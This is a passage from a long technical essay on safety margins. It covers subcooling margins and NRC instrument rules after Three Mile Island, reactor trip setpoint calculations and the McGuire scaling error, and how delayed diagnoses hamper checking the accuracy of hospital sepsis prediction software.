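At 7 megapascals (MPa), about 70 times atmospheric pressure, water boils near 286 °C. Coolant at 280 °C therefore has 6 degrees left. The margin can disappear without any change in temperature:

| Pressure | Water boils at | Margin for coolant at 280 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 15 MPa (about normal for Three Mile Island) | 342 °C | 62 °C |
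| 10 MPa | 311 °C | 31 °C |
| 8 MPa | 295 °C | 15 °C |
| 7 MPa | 286 °C | 6 °C |
| 6.4 MPa | 280 °C | 0 °C |

Someone watching the thermometer alone would see a steady 280 °C all the way down the table.

The margin is calculated from measured pressure and temperature, so errors in either affect it. Near 7 MPa the boiling point changes by about 9.7 degrees per MPa, so a typical pressure error of 0.2 MPa shifts it by 1.9 degrees. If the thermometer has a typical error of 2 degrees and the errors are independent, the combined error is √(1.9² + 2²), or about 2.8 degrees. Multiplying by 1.645 for 95% confidence gives 4.6 degrees. An operator who reads a margin of 6 degrees can therefore be 95% confident only that the true margin is at least about 1.4 degrees.

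The lag needs an allowance too. Before the accident, the coolant at Three Mile Island averaged a little over 300 °C, so the crew started with slightly less than 40 degrees of margin. They had none after five and a half minutes, a loss of about 7 degrees a minute. The danger lies below the limit of zero, as it did with the rods at Chernobyl, so for a one-minute lag the setpoint is

0 + 4.6 + (7 × 1) ≈ 12 °C

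In April 1979 US regulators gave operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors a more cautious margin. If low pressure had started injection automatically, operators were in most cases to leave it on until the coolant was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point. With the errors assumed here, that margin would cover a lag of just over three minutes. Under the instruction, a high pressurizer level alone no longer justified cutting the flow.

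The subcooling margin is most useful before the coolant boils. Once it boils, the water and steam in the core are both at the saturation temperature, and the margin stays at zero whether the reactor has lost a tenth of its water or half. The margin changes again only when some of the fuel is above the water and heats the steam around it past the boiling point, and by then the fuel is already in danger. In between, operators need to know how much water is left in the reactor vessel.

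### What regulators required

In its first recommendations, published in July 1979, an NRC task force called for plants to install either a reliable, direct indication of the position of their relief and safety valves or a reliable indication of flow downstream of them. Flow is still a proxy for position, but unlike the old light, it differs between a closed valve and one stuck open. The task force also wanted control rooms to show how much emergency water was reaching each steam generator, so that operators wouldn't have to infer it from the sound of running pumps or a row of valve lights.

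The task force first asked plants for analysis, procedures and training that would help operators use existing instruments to recognize low water and poor core cooling promptly. It then wanted plans for more direct measurements, such as the water level in the reactor vessel. Plants with pressurized water reactors also had to add a subcooling meter. NRC's *Input to SSER for Comanche Peak Units 1 and 2*, a safety review of a Texas plant, traces the final requirement to a decision by the agency's commissioners on November 4, 1982. The complete system was to include a subcooling monitor to show the approach to boiling, some means of tracking how much water remained during the loss that follows, and thermometers where the coolant leaves the core, which can reveal fuel that is no longer under water.

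Three Mile Island already had thermometers at the top of the core, but the computer printed question marks for any temperature above 700 °F (371 °C). When technicians took readings by hand later that morning, some were above 2,000 °F. Managers distrusted the high readings, partly because others were implausibly low.

According to the task force, NRC's staff and its advisory committee on reactor safety had pressed for years for better ways to follow an accident, and the agency already had a guide on the subject. The guide's second revision, in December 1980, named the quantities to measure and the range each instrument should cover. NRC's *item 34 instruments monitoring radiation and process variables during accidents* explains that these ranges extended to "beyond design basis" accidents, which are worse than those the plant's designers had to plan for. The first reason that the third revision,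 NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.97* (1983), gives for these instruments is that operators need them to take preplanned manual actions.

A fixed list is easy to inspect against, but it reflects the accidents considered when it was written. The fourth revision instead endorsed an industry standard that NRC describes as setting flexible, performance-based criteria for choosing and designing the instruments. NRC's *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) announced a fifth revision, which added quantities that operators may monitor in a severe accident. NRC let existing plants keep following earlier guidance as long as the basis of their licenses did not change.

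Regulators also wanted the most important information in one place. *Safety parameter display systems* dates the requirement for a safety parameter display at every plant to November 1980, and its clarification to December 1982. NRC asked for a concise display of critical variables to help operators judge the plant's safety "rapidly and reliably". Operators would use it every day, but its main purpose was to help them in abnormal conditions. At a minimum, it had to cover the control of the chain reaction, core cooling, the integrity of the coolant system, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building.

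None of these displays would necessarily have shown that someone had left the emergency feedwater valves closed. NRC's *Task I.D* describes a separate proposal to study whether more plants needed a system that shows when safety equipment is bypassed or out of order.

The task force called the need for more reliable operations, rather than better instruments, the most important lesson of the accident. It recommended that every shift include a technical adviser with a degree in science or engineering and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. Such an adviser might have recognized falling pressure and a rising water level as a sign of boiling, even with the old panels.

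### Five things a display should show

The failures at Three Mile Island suggest five things that anyone who must act on a safety rule needs to see. The last column applies them to the coolant in the worked example, assuming its pressure is falling.

| What to show | What went wrong without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The value, and what was measured to get it | The light reported a command, and the level came from a different tank | Subcooling margin 6 °C, from pressure and core-exit temperature |
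| Its age | The alarm printer ran hours late | Measured 5 seconds ago |
| Its validity | Managers distrusted real core temperatures | Pressure sensors agree; one thermometer has failed |
| Its distance from the limit | Operators had to work out the boiling point themselves | Boiling in 3 minutes at the present rate; already below the 28 °C setpoint |
| The action due | The crew cut back the injection | Keep injection running |

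A subcooling meter shows the value and its distance from the limit. The age of the reading matters little if the meter is wired directly to its sensors, but a great deal if a computer collects thousands of readings before displaying any. To show whether the reading is valid, designers need a second sensor or a physical relation to check it against.

The action a display should show is harder to get right, because someone has to choose it in advance. The crew already had an instruction to keep the pressurizer from filling up when its level rose. That instruction suited the events their instructors had foreseen, but following it made this accident much worse, so showing it prominently on a display would not have helped.

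### Experiments with ecological displays

An alternative is to show operators how the plant works, so that they can reason about events nobody foresaw. The engineer Kim Vicente and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed a method for this, called ecological interface design, around 1990. Designers start with the plant's purpose and the physical laws that constrain it, such as the conservation of mass and energy, then work down through its processes to individual pumps and valves. They note what information operators need at each level and display it so that a broken relation between quantities is visible. The more usual mimic display is a diagram of pipes and tanks with readings beside them. An ecological display of a coolant system might instead show the water flowing in against the water flowing out and the amount stored. If the stored amount appeared to rise while more water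 was flowing out than in, an operator would see at once that the leak estimate or the level reading was wrong.

In Vicente's best-known laboratory task, people ran a simulated plant with two heated water tanks. Some used a display that showed only the equipment, and others used one that also showed the balances of mass and energy. *Ecological interface design for a power plant feedwater subsystem* (Dinadis and Vicente, 1996) applied this design method to the part of a power plant where the trouble at Three Mile Island began. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) wrote that laboratory studies had shown ecological displays could improve people's control of a process, but that a shortage of tests in realistic settings was holding back their use in nuclear plants.

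To run such a test, researchers at the universities of Toronto and Waterloo worked with the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program based in Norway. They recruited six licensed crews from Forsmark 3, a Swedish boiling water reactor, to work on a full-scale simulator of the same kind of plant. They compared mimic displays with ecological displays of the secondary side, which includes the turbine and the systems that return water to the reactor. They measured how well the crews did their tasks and how well the crews understood the state of the plant, or situation awareness. Two of the three measures of awareness were based on questions put to the operators, and the third assessed bias in how the operators rated themselves.

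*Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design* (Burns, Jamieson and colleagues, 2007) reported that crews had better awareness with the ecological displays in events beyond the design basis, for which they had no procedures. The study did not find the same benefit in events within the design basis, for which procedures existed. *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues) found a similar pattern in task performance. Crews did markedly better with ecological displays when monitoring for unanticipated events, and about the same on other kinds of task.

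A null result from only six crews is weak evidence. Suppose each crew does better with one display or the other. If the displays were equally good, all six crews would do better with the same one by chance about 3% of the time, and at least five of the six would about 22% of the time. So if even one crew did better with the worse display, the comparison would miss a real advantage under the usual 5% standard. Running more scenarios with each crew makes the measurements steadier, but the sample is still six crews from one plant. The positive finding deserves more weight than the null one because it appeared in both awareness and performance, though both came from the same experiment.

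Anokhin and Ivkin later applied the method to the RBMK, the reactor type used at Chernobyl. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, they tested an ecological display for the drums that separate steam from water. They chose the drums because managing them puts a heavy mental load on operators and the existing displays gave too little help. Licensed staff tried the new display for four months on the Leningrad plant's simulator.

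The Halden results bear on whether a display should tell operators what to do. Burns and colleagues recommended that plants pair ecological displays with task-based ones for situations that procedures cover. A display can reasonably tell operators to keep injection running when the subcooling margin is low, because regulators had studied that case and settled on that action. For an event without a tested procedure, it is safer for the display to show the physical relations without recommending an action.

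### When the sensors behind a calculation fail

An error in any sensor carries over into the values calculated from it, which can look precise while being wrong. If the true pressure is 7 MPa but the sensor reads 8, a subcooling meter calculates a boiling point of 295 °C, so coolant already boiling at 286 °C appears to be 9 degrees below boiling. A temperature sensor that sticks at its last reading is just as dangerous, because the meter still shows a safe margin while the water heats up. A working thermometer can also mislead if it is in the wrong place. After the crew at Three Mile Island stopped the coolant pumps, water no longer flowed steadily from the core past the thermometers in the pipes, so their readings became a poor guide to conditions around the fuel.

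Extra sensors help only if the software combines them sensibly. Suppose the pressure is 7 MPa and three sensors read 7.0, 7.1 and 10.0. Their average is about 8.0, which gives a calculated margin to boiling of 15 degrees for coolant at 280 °C, when the true margin is 6. The median is 7.1, which gives a margin of 7. The median protects against one bad sensor, but not against two that fail the same way, as sensors in the same hot, wet building might.

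Another difficulty with ecological displays is that they draw on many sensors at once. An imbalance between the water flowing in and out may mean a leak or a broken flow meter, and operators can't tell which from the display alone. If they can check the individual readings, an ecological display is still better than a mimic display, where a bad reading looks like any other.

Plants had trouble with far simpler computer displays. When NRC staff reviewed safety parameter displays, they found that half the plants they sampled had invalid data and alarms that could mislead users. They considered this most serious where operators used the display in their emergency procedures. Half the plants also lacked the reliable, accurate display that the rules required. Those plants kept no records of the display's performance, so the staff had to rely on what users told them, including that the system had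 "never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure".

The problem has grown more important as control rooms have gone digital. A 2010 Brookhaven National Laboratory report examined how faults in digital instruments and controls affect displays and the people who use them. The NRC included a version of the report's guidance in the 2020 edition of its guidelines for reviewing control room designs, and later released the revised report because the subject still mattered for safety.

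When a subcooling display receives a bad input, the safest response is to mark the margin as invalid and show the pressure and temperature readings separately, so that operators can look up the boiling point in a table. Operators need to practice this. The 1982 rules for safety parameter displays already called for plants to train operators to handle accidents with and without the display.

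## Reactor trip settings: turning an unmeasurable limit into measurable ones

The fuel in a pressurized water reactor has a limit that no instrument can measure. If a fuel rod gives off heat too fast for the water flowing past it, a film of steam covers the rod. Steam carries heat away poorly, so the metal tube around the fuel can overheat within seconds, before an operator could respond. Nuclear engineers have probably the most developed method for enforcing a limit like this. They calculate in advance which combinations of measurable conditions would bring the fuel close to the limit. They build equipment that trips the reactor, dropping the control rods to stop the chain reaction, before the fuel reaches it.

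### A ratio without an instrument

Boiling on a fuel rod is harmless while small bubbles form on the surface and break away, taking heat with them. Engineers call this nucleate boiling. When the heat flux (the heat leaving each unit of the rod's surface per second) reaches a critical value, the bubbles merge into a film. This is departure from nucleate boiling, or DNB. The departure from nucleate boiling ratio, DNBR, expresses how far away it is:

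DNBR = critical heat flux ÷ actual heat flux at the same place

At a DNBR of 2, the heat flux could double before a film formed. At 1, the film is due to form.

Nobody can measure either quantity in the ratio in a running reactor. A large core holds about 50,000 rods, with no heat sensors on their surfaces. The critical heat flux comes from a correlation, a formula fitted to laboratory tests on heated rods. The test results scatter around it, so the limit has to be higher than 1. Ellenberger, Chen and colleagues (1986) explain in *Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT Trip* how the reactor builder Westinghouse chose the limit. The company wanted a probability of at least 95%, at 95% confidence, that the rod closest to the limit would not reach DNB. It traditionally met that aim by keeping the DNBR above 1.30.

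NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, a template that owners of Westinghouse plants adapt, gives a sample limit of 1.17 for two newer correlations. A more accurate correlation permits a lower limit. If a correlation is right on average and its errors are normally distributed, a limit of 1.30 leaves a 5% chance of DNB when the typical error is about 14%, and a limit of 1.17 leaves the same chance when the typical error is about 9%. If the older and newer correlations predict the same critical heat flux, a limit of 1.17 allows a rod to give off 11% more heat than a limit of 1.30.

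### Limits on the fuel, settings on the instruments

US regulations separate the limit a reactor must not exceed from the reading that triggers protective action. *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every reactor license to include both safety limits and limiting safety system settings. A safety limit protects a physical barrier that contains radioactivity, such as the tube around the fuel. A limiting safety system setting is the reading at which an automatic protective device acts. It must be chosen so that the device corrects an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds the safety limit.

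Unlike in the margin formula for late and inexact readings, the setpoint and the limit here can be values of different quantities. The safety limit is a DNBR of 1.17 and the setting is a temperature difference, so a calculation has to connect them.

If a plant exceeds a safety limit, its owner must shut the reactor down, notify NRC and investigate the cause, and may not restart without the agency's permission. NRC's template allows an hour to stop the chain reaction after a violation of the DNBR limit. The fuel may already have overheated by then, so the automatic setting has to protect it, and the one-hour rule mostly governs what happens afterwards.

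The regulation also requires limiting conditions for operation, which include the starting conditions assumed in the accident calculations. Operators must keep pressure, temperature and the distribution of power within stated ranges even when nothing is wrong. Otherwise an accident could begin from a state that nobody had analyzed, and the trip might come too late.

### The overtemperature trip, term by term

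Westinghouse reactors guard against DNB mainly with the overtemperature ΔT trip. ΔT ("delta-T") is the difference between the temperature of the water leaving the reactor vessel and that of the water entering it. Electronic circuits continuously compare ΔT with a setpoint that moves with conditions in the plant:

ΔT setpoint = K1 − K2 · L · (T − T₀) + K3 · (P − P₀) − f(ΔI)

**ΔT** is a proxy for the reactor's power. At a constant flow, the more heat the core produces, the more the water warms on its way through. This works only while the water leaving the reactor stays liquid, because boiling water absorbs heat without getting hotter. Westinghouse therefore had a separate rule against boiling in the outlet pipes to keep the proxy valid. Ellenberger and colleagues noted that this rule was "not a core protection limit". The pressurizer level at Three Mile Island had no such protection, and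 it became misleading once water boiled elsewhere.

**K1** is a preset value, given as a percentage of the ΔT at full power. The other terms raise or lower the setpoint from that value.

**T** is the average coolant temperature and **T₀** its normal value at full power. **P** is the pressure in the pressurizer and **P₀** its normal value. As with the subcooling margin, a higher temperature or a lower pressure brings the water closer to boiling, so either one lowers the setpoint. K2 and K3 determine how strongly the setpoint responds to each.

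**ΔI** describes how power is distributed between the top and bottom of the core. Long vertical neutron detectors outside the reactor vessel are each divided into an upper and a lower half, and ΔI is the upper signal minus the lower. If too much power comes from one end of the core, some rods there may be near DNB even though total power is normal. The function f(ΔI) is zero when ΔI is within a middle band and lowers the setpoint when ΔI is outside it.

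An example shows how far the setpoint can move. The value of K2 is one that the McGuire plant in North Carolina used, 2.22 percentage points per degree Fahrenheit, and the rest of the numbers are invented:

| Condition | Effect on setpoint (% of full-power ΔT) |
|---|---|
| Preset value K1 | 120.0 |
| Coolant 5 °F above normal | −11.1 |
| Pressure 50 psi below normal, at 0.1 point per psi | −5.0 |
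| Power concentrated near the top of the core | −3.0 |
| Setpoint | 100.9 |

None of these deviations is large, but together they take away nearly all the room above full power.

**L** compensates for delay. The water takes time to reach the temperature sensors, and the sensors respond slowly, so when the temperature is rising, the water is probably already hotter than the reading. Engineers write the circuit as L = (1 + τ₁s) ÷ (1 + τ₂s), where τ₁ and τ₂ are times in seconds and s stands for the rate of change, not the measurement error as in the margin formula. If the temperature rises steadily at r degrees per second, the output settles at r · (τ₁ − τ₂) degrees above the reading.

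The NRC's template gives sample values for a similar circuit, which starts emergency injection when the pressure in a steam line falls. The setpoint is 675 psi, and the time constants are 50 and 5 seconds. If the pressure falls steadily by 2 psi per second, the circuit subtracts 90 psi from the reading, so it acts when the reading is still 765 psi. This allowance applies only while the reading is changing and is proportional to the rate of change, unlike the fixed allowance in the margin formula. The drawback is that the circuit also magnifies electrical noise, since with these time constants it initially multiplies a sudden jump in the signal by ten.

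The times themselves can be wrong. In a letter in NRC's files, Westinghouse answers questions from Duquesne Light, owner of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, about errors in these circuits. The plant's specifications gave exactly the times the safety analyses had assumed.

Each plant has three or four separate channels, and the reactor trips when two of them reach the trip setting. A single channel therefore can't cause a trip by failing high or prevent one by failing low.

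### Where the coefficients come from

Signals from two detector halves give little information about the power distribution in a core with 50,000 fuel rods. Many distributions produce the same ΔI, just as many control rod arrangements at Chernobyl gave the same reactivity margin. Westinghouse's engineers therefore looked for the worst distributions.

They began with a reference power shape that peaked in the middle of the core. For that shape, they calculated which combinations of power, temperature and pressure would bring the DNBR down to 1.30 or make the outlet water boil, and this gave them K1, K2 and K3. They then generated unfavorable shapes with more power at the top or bottom, and used a computer program to find the power at which the DNBR would reach 1.30 for each one. The lower edge of these results gave them f(ΔI).

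The engineers checked the result by simulating five kinds of event with a more detailed model that followed the core and the cooling system together. The events included control rods withdrawing when they shouldn't, a turbine valve opening by mistake, and someone changing the amount of boron, a neutron absorber, in the coolant. The engineers varied the starting conditions and rod speeds to find the worst version of each event. The trip function proved more cautious than the simulations required. The input to the DNBR calculation that describes how power peaks as rods move had also proved cautious for 50 rod positions in nearly 30 plants.

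Westinghouse considered the method applicable to all its plants with these trips. NRC accepted the method, but its reviewers recommended it only for plants that kept the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within a narrow band. They also wanted the standard shapes checked again after any change that might affect the power distribution.

### Computers that estimate DNBR

Reactors from Combustion Engineering, another US builder, instead use core protection calculators, which estimate the DNBR itself while the reactor runs and trip the reactor when the estimate gets too low. *CPC Functional Design Requirements* lists the plants that had them: the second unit at Arkansas Nuclear One, Waterford in Louisiana, Palo Verde in Arizona, and San Onofre in California, which has since closed.

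*Core Protection Calculators*, a set of NRC training slides, describes the calculation. The computer takes neutron signals from three heights, the positions of the control rods, the temperatures of the water entering and leaving the core, and signals from the four coolant pumps. It corrects the neutron signals for shielding by rods and cool water, and for neutrons that each detector picks up from other heights. It estimates power once from neutrons and once from ΔT, and uses the higher figure. It uses the rod positions to look up how unevenly power is spread across the core, and the three neutron signals to reconstruct how power varies with height. It then calculates the DNBR for the hottest part of the core.

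| | Overtemperature ΔT trip | Core protection calculator |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | ΔT with a moving setpoint | Estimated DNBR with a fixed limit |
| Power shape | Difference between top and bottom | Three heights and actual rod positions |
| Main caution | Assumes the worst shape for each difference | Allows for errors in the reconstruction |
| DNBR calculation | In advance, by engineers | Continuously, by computer |

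With better information about the shape, the calculator doesn't have to treat every lopsided core as the worst one. But its DNBR is still an estimate from instruments outside the fuel, and it relies on a correlation, as the Westinghouse method does. The calculation also takes time. Musick, an engineer at Combustion Engineering, patented a way of setting operating limits with enough margin to cover the delays in sensing, calculating and acting.

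Operators also benefit from the estimate. *Digital core monitoring and protection systems* describes a separate monitoring system that continuously shows them how much margin remains, so they can correct a slow decline long before the automatic system has to act.

Designers still simplify the calculation to make it fast enough, and some of the remaining margin covers the uncertainty this adds. Framatome's *Integrable High-Speed Data Processor* (2025), a sales sheet from a French reactor company, advertises faster hardware that can reduce this uncertainty by running more complex calculations in real time.

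### Working out a setting

Between the safety limit and the setpoint, engineers define an analytical limit, the reading at which the safety analysis assumes the trip begins. The margin between the safety limit and the analytical limit allows for the time the reactor takes to respond, and the margin between the analytical limit and the setpoint allows for instrument errors.

The current US standard for the instruments' part is ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), which the International Society of Automation reaffirmed in 2025. NRC endorses it in Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.105, from February 2021. The standard treats random errors and biases differently:

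total allowance = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) + biases

Each e is a random error large enough to cover 95% of cases. Independent errors are rarely all large and in the same direction at once, so adding them directly would overstate the total, and the square root of the sum of their squares is used instead. A bias shifts the reading the same way every time, so it is added directly.

Suppose the DNBR reaches its limit when ΔT is at 126% of its full-power value. In the safety analysis, ΔT rises by at most 1 percentage point per second, and the compensating circuit leaves 6 seconds of delay uncovered. The analytical limit is then 126 − 6 = 120%. The random errors, in percentage points, are 2.0 for the measurement of full power used in calibration, 2.5 for the temperature sensors, 1.0 for pressure, 1.0 for the electronics and 1.5 for drift. There is also a bias of 1.0 because the water temperature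 varies across the outlet pipe.

√(2.0² + 2.5² + 1.0² + 1.0² + 1.5²) + 1.0 = 3.8 + 1.0 = 4.8

The setpoint is 120 − 4.8, or about 115. Direct addition would have given an allowance of 9 and a setpoint of 111. Westinghouse originally added the errors directly. When it later switched to the statistical method, recalculations for several plants confirmed that the old allowances had been larger than necessary.

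The discount applies only if the errors are independent. If the calibration and temperature errors had a common cause, such as a faulty reference thermometer, they would rise and fall together, and the engineers should add them before squaring. The allowance would then grow from 4.8 to about 6, and the setpoint would fall to 114.

The standard calls for 95% confidence as well as 95% probability because engineers estimate each error from a limited number of tests. The 1.645 standard deviations in the margin formula are enough only with unlimited data. To be 95% confident of covering 95% of errors in one direction, an engineer needs about 1.9 standard deviations with 100 tests and about 2.9 with ten. If there are too few data for a usable estimate, the standard calls for a documented upper bound instead.

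### Drift

Instruments drift from their calibration. In an NRC example, the maker of a pressure transmitter allows for a drift of 0.25% of its range every six months, and the plant calibrates it every 24 months. If the instrument drifts steadily in one direction, the allowance for 24 months should be 4 × 0.25 = 1%. If each six-month change is independent of the last, it should be √4 × 0.25 = 0.5%. Regulators and the industry discussed for years which calculation was right.

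The larger figure is more cautious when engineers set the distance between the setpoint and the analytical limit, but the smaller figure is more cautious when technicians test whether the instrument has drifted too far, because a generous tolerance would let a failing instrument pass. A footnote in the 2018 standard mentions both uses.

The NRC's template includes a sample schedule for such tests. For the instruments that start emergency injection, operators compare the channels with one another every 12 hours. Technicians test each channel's electronics every 184 days and calibrate the whole channel every 18 months. Plants may extend an interval by 25%, so the allowance for drift between calibrations has to cover 22.5 months.

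At each test, technicians record the setting before they adjust anything. The as-found tolerance is the largest deviation that normal drift and test error can explain. The as-left tolerance is the narrower band in which technicians must leave the setting.

Suppose a channel should start injection when pressure falls to 1,850 psi, the template's sample value, and that its as-found tolerance is 5 psi either way. Technicians find it set at 1,842 psi, which is outside the tolerance but still above the template's absolute minimum of 1,839. A plant that checked only the minimum would readjust the channel and return it to service. Under the current rule, someone must first find out whether the channel is working properly. A channel found at 1,858 psi would need the same check, even though it would act early, because an unexplained change in either direction can mean that a part is failing.

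If the technicians can't return the setting to within the as-left tolerance, they must declare the channel inoperable. For a function that needs two of three channels to agree, the plant then usually has 72 hours to put the bad channel permanently into its tripped state, so that either of the other two can trigger the injection alone. This keeps the protection but makes a false start more likely. If the plant misses the deadline, it has six hours to stop the chain reaction.

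The rules are this detailed because earlier practice was poor. According to the NRC, too little allowance for drift and changing conditions may have let plants run outside their permitted values. When plant owners later calculated their settings formally, they found that some differed from those in their own calibration procedures. Many older minimum and maximum values were never based on a consistent analysis.

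### An error in every channel

NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991) describes a mistake at McGuire that neither the statistics nor the routine tests caught in eight years. In 1983, the plant's owner, Duke Power, adapted the overtemperature trip to a new type of fuel and raised K2 from 1.33 to 2.22 points per degree Fahrenheit. The mistake was in how Duke's engineers scaled the circuit. An amplifier reached its maximum output when the average coolant temperature was about 597 °F (314 °C), although the circuit was supposed to work up to 630 °F (332 °C). Above 597 °F, the setpoint stopped falling as the water got hotter.

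Ten degrees above that point, the setpoint would have been about 22 percentage points too high, while the worked example allows less than 5 for all instrument error. Having several channels didn't help, because Duke had scaled them all the same way. Engineers found the mistake in July 1991, while preparing the settings for another load of fuel, and corrected it by replacing resistors. Duke's Catawba plant had the same fault, and within two weeks another company reported similar conditions at Byron and Braidwood in Illinois.

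A formula that combines independent errors cannot allow for a mistake like this, because it isn't random and anyone who knew of it as a bias would have corrected it. To reveal it, a test had to feed the circuit a temperature near the top of its range and compare the resulting setpoint with the equation. Tests near normal operating temperature would have found nothing wrong.

NRC's *IN 91-52, Supplement 1* (1992) cites a Westinghouse analysis that found the DNBR could have dropped below its design value of 1.3 in an accident, though not below 1.0. This is only partly reassuring, because at exactly 1.0 a rod has about an even chance of reaching DNB, according to the correlation. Below 1.3, the only margin left against a steam film forming on the fuel was the allowance engineers had made for errors in the correlation.

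### How much of this depends on the reactor

The method works as well as it does because of what engineers know about reactors. They can repeatedly heat rods in a laboratory and measure the error in the correlation's predictions. The laws that link heat, flow and temperature are the same at every plant and do not change over time. Heat, neutron levels and valve positions can change only so fast, which limits how quickly an accident can develop.

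Westinghouse had been calculating power distributions for several years when a new phenomenon appeared in its plants, in which the fuel became denser and local power rose in some rods. The instruments had been working correctly, but the calculation that connected their readings to the fuel had not accounted for this effect. The company had to recalculate its settings, including those of a companion trip that keeps the center of the fuel from melting. In some cases it had to lower that trip's basic setting from 118% of full power or restrict the use of certain control rods.

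The engineers also simplified their analysis by restricting how operators ran the reactors. Until 1974, almost any power distribution counted as normal as long as the control rods were high enough, so the analysis had to cover some very uneven ones. Westinghouse then introduced an operating method that kept the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within a narrow band, which left fewer situations to analyze.

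### Is there too much margin?

One complaint about the method is that its precautions pile up. The DNBR limit allows for errors in the correlation, the coefficients assume the worst power shape, the safety analysis assumes the worst version of each event, and the setpoint then allows for instrument error. If two independent allowances each fail 5% of the time, both fail in only one case in 400. The fuel is therefore usually much safer than the stated 95% suggests, but the calculation doesn't show how much safer. Some precautions also remain after the reasons for them are gone. After 1974, several older Westinghouse plants kept settings that their engineers had calculated for the wider range of operation.

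The opposite complaint is that the statistics treat errors as more random than they are. Technicians at a plant use the same procedures and often the same reference instruments, so their mistakes can affect every channel in the same way. The square-root method then underestimates the combined error.

The McGuire case supports both complaints. The error there was far larger than any allowance for instrument error, and it affected every channel. But the combined precautions elsewhere in the calculation would have kept the DNBR from falling below 1.0, which is a reason to be cautious about removing margin just because no one can name the error it covers.

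In July 2026, NRC proposed its largest revision of U.S. reactor licensing in decades, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism. The major provisions in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* don't include a change to 10 CFR 50.36, so the two levels of limits would remain. But plant owners could change some of their methods of analysis without prior NRC review if they had an acceptable program for checking their models and quantifying the uncertainty. Such a program might catch an effect like that of the denser fuel sooner, but not necessarily a mistake like McGuire's, where the equation was right but the amplifier could not carry it out.

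## Hospital prediction models whose accuracy is known only later

Hospitals that use software to predict illness learn how accurate it is from what later happens to patients, which can take weeks or years to establish. They can't check the software by feeding it a known signal, the way technicians at a nuclear plant can test an instrument for drift.

Hundreds of US hospitals run software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Suppose one of them adopts the rule "withdraw the alert if its sensitivity falls below 50%." Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients for whom the software raised an alert:

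sensitivity = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of sepsis patients with an alert, and FN (false negatives) is the number without one. The hospital can count its alerts every day, but it doesn't know that day which alerts were right or how many patients without an alert had sepsis.

### Why the diagnoses come late

Doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing. Karandeep Singh, a physician who helped evaluate a sepsis prediction model, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain only after the fact.

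Researchers assign the sepsis diagnosis later, from the patient's record. Under Sepsis-3, a common definition, a patient has sepsis if staff suspected an infection and the patient's organ function got markedly worse between 48 hours before that suspicion and 24 hours after it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected if the patient had a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Some of this evidence doesn't exist yet on the day of the alert.

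Billing codes usually come even later, after the patient has gone home. For slower diseases, the delay can be much longer. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) notes that blood tests can indicate diabetes, poor kidney function or low hemoglobin for years before anyone enters a diagnosis.

Some patients with sepsis are never recorded as having it, because under Sepsis-3 a patient whom nobody tested or treated for infection can't count as a case. If the software and the staff both miss someone, that patient isn't counted as a false negative, and the measured sensitivity is too high. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines a similar problem in intensive care, where researchers know a test result only if a clinician ordered the test. Correcting only for the missing results, or only for differences between hospitals' patients, can still give a wrong estimate of how well a model will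 perform at a new hospital.

Even with instant diagnoses, a hospital would have to wait for enough cases to measure a model's accuracy. It would need about 370 sepsis patients to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The University of Michigan's hospital, which had about 11 usable cases a day in Wong and colleagues' data, would need a month. MetroHealth in Cleveland, with about five a day, would need 11 weeks.

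### When an alert prevents the illness it predicted

Suppose 100 patients would become seriously ill without the software, and it raises an alert for 60 of them. Its sensitivity is 60%. Doctors treat those 60 early, and half of them never develop the illness. The record now shows 30 ill patients with alerts and 40 without:

30 ÷ (30 + 40) = 43%

Under the hospital's rule, staff would withdraw an alert that had just prevented 30 illnesses, because the alert would look less accurate the more illnesses the treatment prevented.

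Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, was off by about 65%. They also derived a correction, which in numbers of patients is

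true sensitivity = 1 − missed ÷ (observed ill + prevented)

In the example, that gives 1 − 40 ÷ (70 + 30) = 60%. The hospital can count the missed and observed cases, but it has to estimate how many illnesses the alerts prevented. The estimate is valid only if researchers have accounted for everything that affects both who gets treated and who falls ill, and no test can confirm that they have. The method also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient, but the most widely used sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. A hospital could avoid the estimate by withholding alerts about randomly chosen patients, but that might endanger those patients once staff rely on the alerts.

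Alerts can also make the measured sensitivity too high. An alert may prompt staff to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. A patient whose organs are failing for another reason may then count as a sepsis case that the software predicted. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledged this risk but found no significant change in the sepsis rate after hospitals installed a new model. This is only partly reassuring, because the rate would also stay level if extra diagnoses offset prevented cases.

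After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions can make it impossible to observe whether a patient would have recovered, and this happens with the patients for whom doctors most need a forecast. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) used experts' guesses in place of the missing outcomes, while warning that these might be wrong. Models that performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes predicted substantially different chances of recovery for those whose outcomes were missing.

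### The Epic Sepsis Model

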